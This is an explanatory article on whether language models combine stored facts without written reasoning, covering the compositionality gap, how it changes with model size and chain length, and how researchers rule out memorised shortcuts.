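# How combining stored facts without written reasoning changes with model size and chain length

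## What does it mean for a language model to combine stored facts without writing out its reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts the next piece well across a huge collection of documents. These numbers end up storing many facts about the world. For example, a model can answer that Stevie Wonder is the singer of "Superstition" and, when asked separately, that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. If a user asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" and tells the model to reply with only the name, the model has to combine the two facts without writing down the singer's name first.

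Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning. Each hop uses one fact to get from an entity to a related entity or value. "Latent" means the model writes nothing between the question and the answer. The usual alternative is chain of thought (CoT), where the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering, so a latent answer is also called a "no-CoT" answer.

Researchers study this partly for safety. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out that people can monitor a model's reasoning only if the model has to write it down, and they treat two-hop questions as a small test of whether it does. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) also give a practical reason in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* If a model memorises compound facts separately, correcting one basic fact in its weights will leave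 the compound facts that depend on it wrong.

### How a model recalls one fact

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received:

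vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again.

Facts sit largely in the MLPs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) offers a direct demonstration on a small scale: swapping one MLP for another inside a transformer edits the facts that the transformer returns. How recall works is less obvious, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced it for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found three steps:

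- In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name.
- Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
- In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pull the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the enriched name.

Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the final position to the subject's tokens. When they did so in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They studied two fairly small models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and used only prompts that the models completed correctly. Attention extracted the answer in about 70% of cases, so it is the usual route but not the only one.

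The lookup starts from a name in the input, but a two-hop question leaves out the name needed for the second lookup.

### The two-hop question

Yang and colleagues write a fact as a function: a relation *r* takes an entity *e* and returns another entity. They pick relations with a single answer, or at least a single well-known one. The example then looks like this:

- *r*₁(*e*₁) = *e*₂: singer("Superstition") = Stevie Wonder
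- *r*₂(*e*₂) = *e*₃: mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula
- *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)) = *e*₃: mother(singer("Superstition")) = Lula

Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two hops. The prompt describes him as "the singer of 'Superstition'" but doesn't name him. Chain length is the number of hops a question needs, each depending on the result of the one before. A question about the birthplace of the mother of the singer of "Superstition" needs three hops.

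The notation describes the question but doesn't specify how a model reaches the answer. If "Superstition" and "Lula" often appear in the same documents, the weights may hold a direct link between them, and the model can answer without recalling Stevie Wonder. This shortcut makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the model combined stored facts.

### Why writing the bridge entity down helps

In a forward pass, information moves through the layers in one direction, so the first fact the model needs has to be stored in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The model must first find John Lennon and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. Suppose the fact about the performer is in the 20th layer and the fact about the marriage is in the 10th. By the time the model has found Lennon, the computation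 has already passed the layer that holds the marriage.

Bad ordering cannot fully explain the difficulty, though. If facts were stored at random depths, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, so two-hop accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the weights hold some facts in more than one place.

Writing "John Lennon" removes the ordering problem by splitting the task into two one-hop questions. The name becomes part of the input, so the next forward pass can use every layer for the second lookup.

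*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that information can travel at most *L* steps in one pass through a model with *L* layers, however long the input. Only emitting a token and feeding it back adds more steps. This limit is the model's serial depth, the longest sequence of dependent computations it can make before it must emit a token. He, Fan and colleagues tested the rule on small transformers that had to multiply out a sequence of symbols. With written steps, the models solved every length they tried. Without written steps, accuracy held up on short sequences and collapsed on long ones, and models with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences.

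The theory's strict limits apply to tasks whose number of dependent steps grows with the input, so they don't rule out latent two-hop answers. A two-hop question needs two lookups, and a model with dozens of layers should have enough depth for both. Whether training produces a model that uses its layers this way is an empirical question.

Written steps probably also help by putting the bridge entity into a form that the model can use. In training, facts about Stevie Wonder mostly appear next to his written name. When a model answers a two-hop question without written steps, it represents him only as a pattern in some middle layer, and training may have done little to teach the later layers to look up facts from such a pattern. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for small models.

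*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Chen trained small transformers on invented facts and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. Standard models answered almost none correctly. Zhang and Chen then built models that run twice and receive the bridge entity in the same form as an input token for the second run. Two of the three versions became almost perfect when trained only on the answers. When the models were trained on every token, as real language models are, accuracy rose and then declined, so the form of the bridge entity is not the only obstacle either.

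### Measuring combination apart from recall

A model can miss a two-hop question because it lacks one of the facts or because it fails to join them. Raw accuracy mixes the two failures. Researchers therefore ask the single-fact questions separately and keep only the cases in which the model gets all of them right. Let *K* be the number of those cases, and *C* the number among them in which the model also answers the combined question correctly without written steps. Then:

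latent composability = *C* / *K*

compositionality gap = (*K* − *C*) / *K* = 1 − *C* / *K*

The gap is the older measure. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) credit it to Press and colleagues, who documented it in the GPT-3 models in 2022. The paper reports that the gap persists in newer models.

Dividing by *K* keeps a model from scoring higher just because it has stored more facts. In an invented example, a model has both facts for 400 of 1,000 two-hop questions and combines them correctly for 100, so its composability is 25% and its gap is 75%. A successor has both facts for 800 of the questions and combines them correctly for 200. It gets twice as many right because it has more facts, but it is no better at combining them, so its composability is still 25%.

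Published figures are not all calculated the same way. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) introduced latent composability in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* and apply further exclusions. They delete the starting entity from the question and drop the case if the model still produces the right answer, since it may be guessing. They also drop cases in which the model lists several candidates or writes the bridge entity before answering. A composability figure with these exclusions and a gap figure without them need not add up to 100%. Because *K* contains different questions for each model, they compare models only on questions for which all of them have both facts.

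The term "compositionality gap" is also calculated in more than one way. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark that joins a commonsense step to a mathematical one, reports a gap of 29%, found by subtraction. Models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases and the combined problem in 51%. With the formula above, the same averages would give about 36% (29 divided by 80), assuming that all the combined successes came from cases where the models also solved both steps separately.

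A model's composability can be much higher when it writes out its steps. On the dataset of Yang, Kassner and colleagues, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 92.8% with written steps and 7.6% without. The researchers suspect the difference comes mainly from writing out the bridge entity.

### How much accuracy should a longer chain cost?

Even a model that combined facts perfectly would do worse on longer chains, because each added fact is another it might fail to recall. If it recalls each fact with probability *p*, independently of the others, it recalls all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ, which is the independent-steps baseline. In the last row of the table, each join between two facts also fails half the time.

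| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall per fact, perfect joining | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 80% recall per fact, perfect joining | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 95% recall per fact, half of joins fail | 45% | 21% | 10% |

When a model recalls single facts well, missing facts alone lower its accuracy only slowly as chains get longer. Suppose a model gets 95% of single-fact questions right and 30% of two-hop questions. The baseline for two-hop questions is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), so missing facts explain about 10 of the 70 lost points and failed combination explains the other 60.

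The baseline *p*ⁿ assumes that a model's chances of having each fact are independent, which is a simplification. A model that has one fact about a famous singer probably has others, which pushes the true figure above *p*ⁿ. This hardly matters at 95% recall, where the chance of having all four facts lies between 80% and 95% however the facts are related. At 50% recall, the chance of having both of two facts could be anywhere from zero to 50%, so the baseline of 25% is only a rough guide. Measuring *K* directly avoids the assumption, so the baseline is most useful where a study reports only overall accuracy.

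### What "bigger" can mean

A larger model usually means one with more parameters. The number of parameters determines how much a model can store, and estimates collected in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) put this at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li also tested 93 models with published sizes on obscure facts and found that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. More parameters should therefore raise *p*.

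The number of layers in a model is separate from its number of parameters and affects its serial depth. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which have 32, 80 and 126 layers respectively. From the smallest to the largest, parameters grow about fiftyfold and layers fourfold. Much of the difference comes from greater width, meaning longer vectors, which adds storage without adding sequential steps.

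Across model families, a model with more parameters can have fewer layers. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, while GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers, which is four times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 but fewer than half as many layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its sub-networks for each token, so only 49 billion of its parameters are active at a time. For such models, Li found that total parameter count predicts factual knowledge better than active parameter count.

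Training data can grow while the parameter count stays the same. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both include a 70-billion-parameter model, but the training text grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. A larger training set contains more mentions of rare facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and found that accuracy depended on both parameter count and the amount of literature on the topic. A larger training set also contains more documents that mention the first entity and the final answer together, which can give the model a shortcut to the answer.

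One model may answer two-hop questions more accurately than another because it recalls facts better, has more capacity for a second lookup, or was trained on text that states the answers directly.

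## Do larger models close the gap between knowing two facts and combining them?

The first study of this question found that larger models did not close the gap. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family, introduced in 2020 in sizes up to 175 billion parameters. As model size increased, accuracy on single facts rose faster than accuracy on two-hop questions, so the compositionality gap did not shrink. Press and colleagues concluded that more powerful models store and recall more facts but do not get correspondingly better at combining them. Written reasoning narrowed the gap, especially when the model asked and answered its own follow-up questions before answering the original one.

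### The Compositional Celebrities test

Press and colleagues needed pairs of facts that a model would probably know separately but would rarely have seen together. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, draws such pairs from famous people and the places they come from. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, reused 6,547 of its questions. These fall into 14 types, each asking for some attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, and 117 countries serve as the bridge entities. One type asks for a telephone calling code. With the painter Frida Kahlo as the subject, it would work like this:

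- First hop: Frida Kahlo's country of birth is Mexico.
- Second hop: Mexico's calling code is +52.
- Two-hop question: what is the calling code of Frida Kahlo's country of birth?

Many documents say that Kahlo was born in Mexico, and many lists give Mexico's calling code as +52, but few writers have a reason to mention Kahlo and +52 together. A model that correctly gives the calling code of Kahlo's country of birth has therefore probably not memorised the pair.

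Countries also seem to be unusually easy bridge entities. In later tests that screened out likely shortcuts, the best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but about 5% when it was a year. The gap on birthplace questions is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model combines other kinds of facts.

### Why the gap can stay flat while models improve

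The gap is measured only on questions whose individual facts the model knows, and that set changes with model size. A small model knows mostly famous facts, while a larger one also knows many rarer facts, so its gap is averaged over a different and probably harder set of questions. If models combine rare facts less reliably than famous ones, a larger model can be better at combining both kinds and still have the same average gap as a smaller model.

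This example uses an invented test of 1,000 two-hop questions, half about famous people and half about obscure ones. Each percentage is the share of questions a model answers correctly out of those where it knows both facts.

| | Small model knows both facts | Small model combines them | Large model knows both facts | Large model combines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous (500 questions) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
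| Obscure (500 questions) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| All (1,000 questions) | 500 | 250 (50%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |

Both models have a gap of 50%, but the large model combines facts more accurately in both groups. Its accuracy on the whole test is 45%, compared with 25% for the small model. Obscure questions lower the large model's average more because they make up four-ninths of the pairs it has stored, compared with a fifth for the small model. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox.

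A short calculation separates the two influences. Suppose the large model faced the small model's mix of questions, 80% famous and 20% obscure. Its composability would then be:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 25% = 61%

That is 11 points better than the small model. Moving to the large model's own mix takes the same 11 points away again.

The example also reproduces the pattern that Press and colleagues reported, in which single-fact knowledge grows faster than two-hop accuracy and the gap stays flat. The share of questions with both facts known rises by 40 points, while two-hop accuracy rises by only 20. This pattern alone does not show whether the larger GPT-3 models were better at combining facts.

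Yang, Kassner and colleagues remove the problem by comparing models only on questions whose facts all the models know. But the weakest model then determines which questions qualify, so the test contains mostly famous facts.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 20 chains of facts so famous that even small models know nearly all of them, for example from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Three models with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters knew 19 or 20 of the 20 facts at each hop, but with the first phrasing they answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. When they failed, they typically stopped at the bridge entity, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The gap is about 40%, but with only 20 questions, a score of 12 is compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 80%. All three models are small, so the result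 establishes a gap at that size but doesn't show how the gap changes with size.

The usual check for whether a model knows a fact can mislead, because a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore also required correct answers across several rephrasings. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the usual check failed this stricter one. Excluding them lowered the overall failure rate on combined questions by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. So part of a measured gap can come from facts the model can recall only in some wordings. Larger models might have more such facts at the edge of their knowledge, but Yu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to tell.

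### The gap in later model families

In newer model families, the gap does shrink with size. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each and averaged the results. Two tasks require facts about the world: finding the birth year of a book's author and finding the capital of the country where a park is located. The other two are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result.

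| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) | 72% gap | 39% gap |
| OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters) | 74% gap | 49% gap |

Composability roughly doubled in both families, from 28% to 61% in Llama 3 and from 26% to 51% in OLMo 2. The gains became smaller as models grew, and the gap was no smaller in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in the 70-billion-parameter one.

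That plateau is weak evidence that size has stopped helping. The larger model also had extra training to follow instructions, so size is not the only difference between the two. Sampling error could also hide a difference of several points, even if both models had known the facts for all 400 examples.

The form of the prompt also affects the gap. Press and colleagues asked full questions, while Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly gave ten solved examples, such as book titles each followed by the author's birth year, and then a new title, so the model had to infer the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction, the gap fell more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. They did not rerun the 405-billion-parameter model with the instruction, so we don't know whether the plateau would remain.

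Some of the gap in this experiment probably has nothing to do with latent reasoning. Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested two models that could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1 still had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same generation that answers directly. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18% with reasoning, and GPT-4o had a gap of 49% without it. A model that can write down the bridge entity should rarely fail because it couldn't do a second lookup within one forward pass. Its remaining errors may come from misreading the task or from scoring that accepts only an exact match.

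The gap also varies widely between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick ran the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 18 tasks, and its gap ranged from 20% to 100%. Across those tasks, the share of examples in which the model knew both steps did not correlate with the share in which it also combined them. A model family's average gap therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

The changing set of known questions affects these figures too. If rarer facts are harder to combine, the improvement on a fixed set of questions would be larger than the 33 points reported for Llama 3. Memorisation has the opposite effect, because a larger model that has stored more compound facts directly will have a smaller gap without combining anything, and these tests do not filter out such answers.

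Balesni and colleagues studied a different gap, between accuracy with and without written steps on two-hop questions about real entities. They report that this gap may be shrinking as models get larger, but they caution that the models may have memorised some of the answers. They regard the effect of size on latent reasoning as an open question.

### What a flat gap implies about scaling

If the gap stays the same as models grow, two-hop accuracy can still rise as they learn more facts, but only up to a ceiling. If composability stayed at 50% at every size, a model that knew every fact in the test would score 50%, and a larger one could do no better. The gap is also easier to interpret near the ceiling, because the set of questions whose facts the model knows barely changes, so any further change in the gap must come mainly from how well the model combines facts.

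Training matters as well as size, so a gap that stays flat within one model family does not show that larger models in general can't combine facts. Yu and colleagues compared three models of similar size that had stable knowledge of 88% to 90% of the single facts. On questions such as whether the telephone or flight came first, the models failed in 0%, 12% and 47% of cases where they knew both dates. They therefore differed far more in combining the facts than in knowing them, though each figure rests on only 17 to 25 cases, and 47% is close to what guessing between two options would give. These questions also differ from two-hop chains, because the model can look up the two dates independently and then compare them, with no bridge entity.

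Yu and colleagues then trained a single 7-billion-parameter model on questions that need several facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 points, depending on the training version, while its stable knowledge of single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. This large gain did not require a larger model, but it carried over only weakly to longer questions left out of training.

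*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) varies model size while controlling which facts the models learn. The gap persisted at every size tested, even though the models recalled single facts almost perfectly. In the main experiments, which used a GPT-2 architecture, two-hop accuracy stayed at chance for facts the model had never seen in combination. The paper attributes the failure to pretraining rather than a lack of capacity. If that is right, adding parameters without changing the training text would do little to help models combine such facts.

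Yang and colleagues studied the internals of LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that signs of the first lookup strengthened with size, but signs of the second did not. They suggest this may be why the gap stayed flat as GPT-3 models grew.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) still cites the GPT-3 finding as evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem. Even the largest Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models kept a substantial gap, which is consistent with that conclusion but does not support the stronger claim that size makes no difference. Later models have also improved in overall accuracy. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, GPT-4 answers 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answers 60%. OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of these models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of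 better training.

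## How can combining facts be told apart from remembering the answer?

A correct answer to a two-hop question is evidence of combining only if the model had no easier way to find it. Researchers therefore either discard questions that offer an easier way, or change the model's internal representation of the bridge entity and check whether the answer changes too.

### How a model can be right without combining

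The best-known shortcut is a direct link between the first entity and the answer. For example, a model can work out where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters by combining two facts, that Coca-Cola makes Fanta and that Coca-Cola has its headquarters in Atlanta. But a model that has often seen "Fanta" and "Atlanta" together can answer without identifying Coca-Cola. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted 25,834 co-occurrences of the two names in English Wikipedia. That count seems too high for a soft drink and may include matches to longer words such as "fantasy". By contrast, they found no passage that mentions both Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, although a question about the head of state of Rivers's country links the two.

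A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Johansson was born may answer "the United States" because it is a common answer to questions about countries. The United States hosted two of the 14 Summer Olympics from 1948 to 2000. If a test's birth years were spread evenly over those Games, a model that always gave this answer would score 14% without recalling any of the birth years.

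A model can sometimes answer correctly from only part of the question, without combining facts. One item in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests asks for the headquarters of the company that makes the Toyota Alphard. Toyota's headquarters are in a city also called Toyota, so a model can copy the answer from the question. A model can also skip a hop, as in Ju and colleagues' example of a question about the languages spoken by Rhode Island's head of government. A model that ignores the governor and names the main language of Rhode Island will also answer "English".

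Some hops are so familiar that they hardly count as a step. For example, "the 17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so asking for that president's birthday is nearly a one-hop question. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* avoids such phrases for this reason.

### How much shortcuts inflate an ordinary test

Ju and colleagues looked for direct links between the first entity and the answer in 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a widely used set of questions with two, three or four hops. The pair appeared together in Wikipedia for more than two-thirds of the questions. This is better read as the share of questions that models might answer by shortcut than the share they do, because not every co-occurrence teaches the model a link, and loose matching of names would inflate the count.

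Results on the same benchmark suggest that the risk is real. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted MQuAKE questions by whether two fairly small models knew all the single facts and whether they also answered the combined question. Their counts give these figures for latent composability:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 44% | 27% | 19% |
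| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 59% | 41% | 41% |

If Llama 3 had the same 59% chance of joining each pair of facts, it would answer about 35% of the three-hop questions and 21% of the four-hop ones. It did better than that, and its accuracy was no lower on four hops than on three. Yet on the question set of January 2026, whose author tried to rule out shortcuts, even the best models were at or near chance on four hops. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to combine four facts better than Gemini 3 Pro, so many of the four-hop successes on MQuAKE are probably shortcuts, though the comparison is rough because the two sets ask about different things.

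Liu and colleagues found signs of direct recall inside the models using Patchscopes, a technique that copies a vector from the middle of one computation into another prompt and decodes it as text. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at about layer 4 on average. The first bridge entity became readable at the name of the starting entity only between layers 5 and 6. A model working through the chain in order should find the bridge first. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model partly recalls the answer directly, and that this has more influence in weaker models and on longer chains. They acknowledge that readings from such early layers are noisy.

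*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove direct shortcuts. The size of the drop must depend on the test. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports that co-occurrence may have inflated apparent progress on factual questions. Arithmetic is less exposed, according to the paper, because the numbers in a problem vary so much, but models take shortcuts there too.

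### How SOCRATES filters its questions

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning") to measure what remains after filtering. Its 7,232 two-hop questions combine relations in 17 ways, and their bridge entities are countries, cities, universities or years.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues did some of the filtering before testing any model. They chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, then searched several billion documents from public training corpora and removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document. The Johansson question would be removed, since many pages mention both the actor and the United States. The same question about a little-known Portuguese novelist born in 1988 would be more likely to stay, because the answer is South Korea and few writers have a reason to mention both the novelist and that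 country.

The rest of the filtering depends on the model being tested. If a model still answers "South Korea" when the question no longer names the novelist, the researchers drop the question for that model. This catches guesses that a search of the training text would miss, because a model can guess a common answer without having seen it next to the first entity.

SOCRATES uses a deliberately strict filter, which discards some questions that models answer by combining facts. Two names can appear in the same document without the model learning a link between them, and a model that has learned a link may still combine the facts. The strictness makes a correct answer to any remaining question stronger evidence that the model combined the facts.

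### Countries, years and model size

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested dozens of open and proprietary models. As noted earlier, the best models reached about 80% latent composability when the bridge was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. So models can combine facts without an obvious shortcut, but their success depends heavily on the type of bridge.

This contrast also explains how GPT-4o could score only 7.6% on the whole dataset. If it got 80% of the country questions right, those questions could make up at most 9.5% of the ones it was scored on (7.6 / 80 = 0.095), even if it got all the others wrong. A model's overall score on SOCRATES therefore depends heavily on the mix of bridge types, and the same model would score much higher on a new dataset with more country questions.

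Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scores 92.8% on the same kinds of question, including those where the intermediate answer is a year. It therefore had the facts and could interpret the questions.

Latent composability rose only slightly with model size, and models that knew more of the single facts tended to combine them somewhat better. Larger models usually know more facts, so these two trends are hard to separate. The size effect looks weaker than in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, where composability roughly doubled from the smallest Llama 3 to the largest. Those tests did not filter out shortcuts, so some of that doubling may come from larger models having memorised more compound facts, though two of the four tasks did not involve facts about the world. An average dominated by very hard questions can also hide progress on easier ones.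 For example, if a model family improved from 40% to 80% on country questions that made up a tenth of the test, and stayed at 5% on the rest, its overall score would rise from 8.5% to only 12.5%.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that the ability to combine facts without written reasoning emerges during pretraining. A model's size doesn't change as it trains, so this ability must depend on the text the model has been trained on as well as its number of parameters.

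### Why might countries be so much easier than years?

Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that, while a model processed a question, the bridge entity was readable from its internal vectors more often for question types with higher composability. So when a model fails on a year question, the first lookup has often not produced the year in a usable form, even though the model can give the year when asked directly.

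That fits with how models recall facts. Geva and colleagues found that the early layers add many attributes to the vector for a name, and for almost any person, company or landmark, the country is probably one of them. Text about a footballer or a river often mentions the country, whereas a birth year tends to appear once, in brackets at the start of a biography, and matters little to the rest of the text. If the country is available early, the model has more layers left for the second lookup. This explanation is plausible, but the contrast between countries and years does not establish it.

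Whether a model can combine facts about an entity may also depend on how its pretraining text described that entity. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* used 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the pretraining text included combined statements, such as one that gave the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. For the others, it contained only single facts. After further training on two-hop questions about some people in the first group, the best model correctly answered 78% of such questions about the rest of that group. For people who had appeared only in single facts, accuracy never rose above 2%.

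Combined statements about countries are common in real text. Journalists write about "the president's home country" or "the capital of the country where the company is based" and often give the answer in the same passage. Few people write about what else happened in the year a novelist was born. If models need to see an entity in combined statements before they can use it as a bridge, countries have a large advantage over years. The experiment doesn't establish what models learn from this exposure. The paper suggests that they form associations specific to each person rather than a general skill of combining facts, but it tested only invented people.

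Models may instead guess a person's country from their name. A Japanese-sounding name suggests Japan, and the model then needs only one fact to give Japan's capital or currency. Deleting the name from the question does not by itself reveal this guess, because it also removes the clue. The model still has to use an unstated country to find the answer, so the second hop is genuine, but the first is closer to guessing from the name than to recalling a fact. A name does not give a similar clue to a specific birth year, such as 1988.

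Numbers themselves are probably not the obstacle. In the January 2026 question set, many bridges are numbers, and some questions pass through a year. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, which is 1943. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the set's two-hop questions correctly when given filler tokens (content-free tokens placed before the answer). The 5% for years is therefore a result for 2024 models on years reached through the history of a person or thing, not a fixed limit on what models can do with years.

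### What the filter can miss when the training data are private

Yang, Kassner and colleagues could search only public text, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their training data. Two names that never appear together in the public text may still appear together in a licensed book or private documents. Searches for names also miss pairs that appear under a nickname, in another spelling or in another language.

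Public corpora give some guidance. Ju and colleagues compared co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia with those in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, a large open training corpus, and found a correlation of 0.74, so pairs that are common in one tend to be common in the other. But that correlation leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and the pairs that matter for SOCRATES are the rarest ones, where a single document changes the count from zero to one.

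How much damage could missed pairs do? Suppose a share *s* of the remaining questions still has a shortcut, and the model gets all of those right. Its composability on the clean questions is then:

(measured composability − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

If 20% of the questions still have shortcuts and the model answers all of those correctly, a measured accuracy of 80% means 75% on the rest. For the country result to fall to the 5% measured for years, the search would have to have missed shortcuts in 79% of the country questions. Shortcuts from pairs of names are very unlikely to be that common, though guesses from the name could be. For years, however, undetected shortcuts in only 5% of the questions would explain every correct answer, so SOCRATES gives little evidence that the models of 2024 could combine facts through a year.

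Exact checks are possible for a few models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches all of OLMo 2's training data, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) indexed about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The index takes up 52 terabytes, and building it took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. According to the same paper, requiring fully public data rules out proprietary models and most open-weight models, which anyone can download. So researchers can check for shortcuts most thoroughly in models well behind the most capable ones.

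The filter also becomes less effective over time, because once a test is public, later models may train on a document that contains both its questions and answers. For this reason, the January 2026 set's author removed a related set of fact-combining questions from the published code and asked readers not to post them. A high score on SOCRATES by a model trained in 2026 would be weaker evidence of combining facts than the same score in 2024.

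### Choosing the training data

Researchers who choose the training data can measure shortcuts instead of searching for them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), models learn facts from a known collection, so researchers can count the two-hop test questions whose first entity and answer also occur together in a single fact. There were 528 such questions out of 6,133, so a model that relied only on these pairs could score no higher than 8.6%. A second baseline, for guessing, is the score from always giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common city. A score well above both baselines needs another explanation.

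Balesni and colleagues teach models invented facts, so the models cannot be remembering the answer. However, models may handle facts learned this way differently from those learned in pretraining.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut and see whether a model uses it. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) did this with COCONUT, a method that trains a model to reason by passing vectors between steps instead of words. The questions came with supporting text, and for some models the training text contained an artificial clue to the answer. Those models scored almost 100% when the clue pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no clue and nearly zero when it pointed to a wrong one. Models trained without clues scored a little over 60% in every case. Because the facts were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't test recall from the weights. But it shows that a model can come to rely almost entirely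 on a shortcut that works during training, and that accuracy on questions like the training ones would not reveal the problem.

### Changing the bridge entity

Another test is to change the bridge while keeping the question the same. The model's answer should change to match if it uses the bridge, and stay the same if it goes straight from the first entity to the answer.

Ju and colleagues examined whether models combine facts or remember the answer by using knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in the model's weights. In one example, a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games. Researchers edit the host to France and ask which continent will host the Games. A model that combines facts should now answer "Europe", while one with a direct link between the Games and the old answer will still answer "Asia". Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of failed edits on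 multi-hop questions in GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to such shortcuts. The entities in these failures tended to co-occur more often in the training corpora.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed the bridge while the model was answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin" when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The bridge here is the state, Texas. The researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity that represent Texas and switched on those for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Since the question still mentioned Dallas, the new answer must have depended on which state the model had represented internally.

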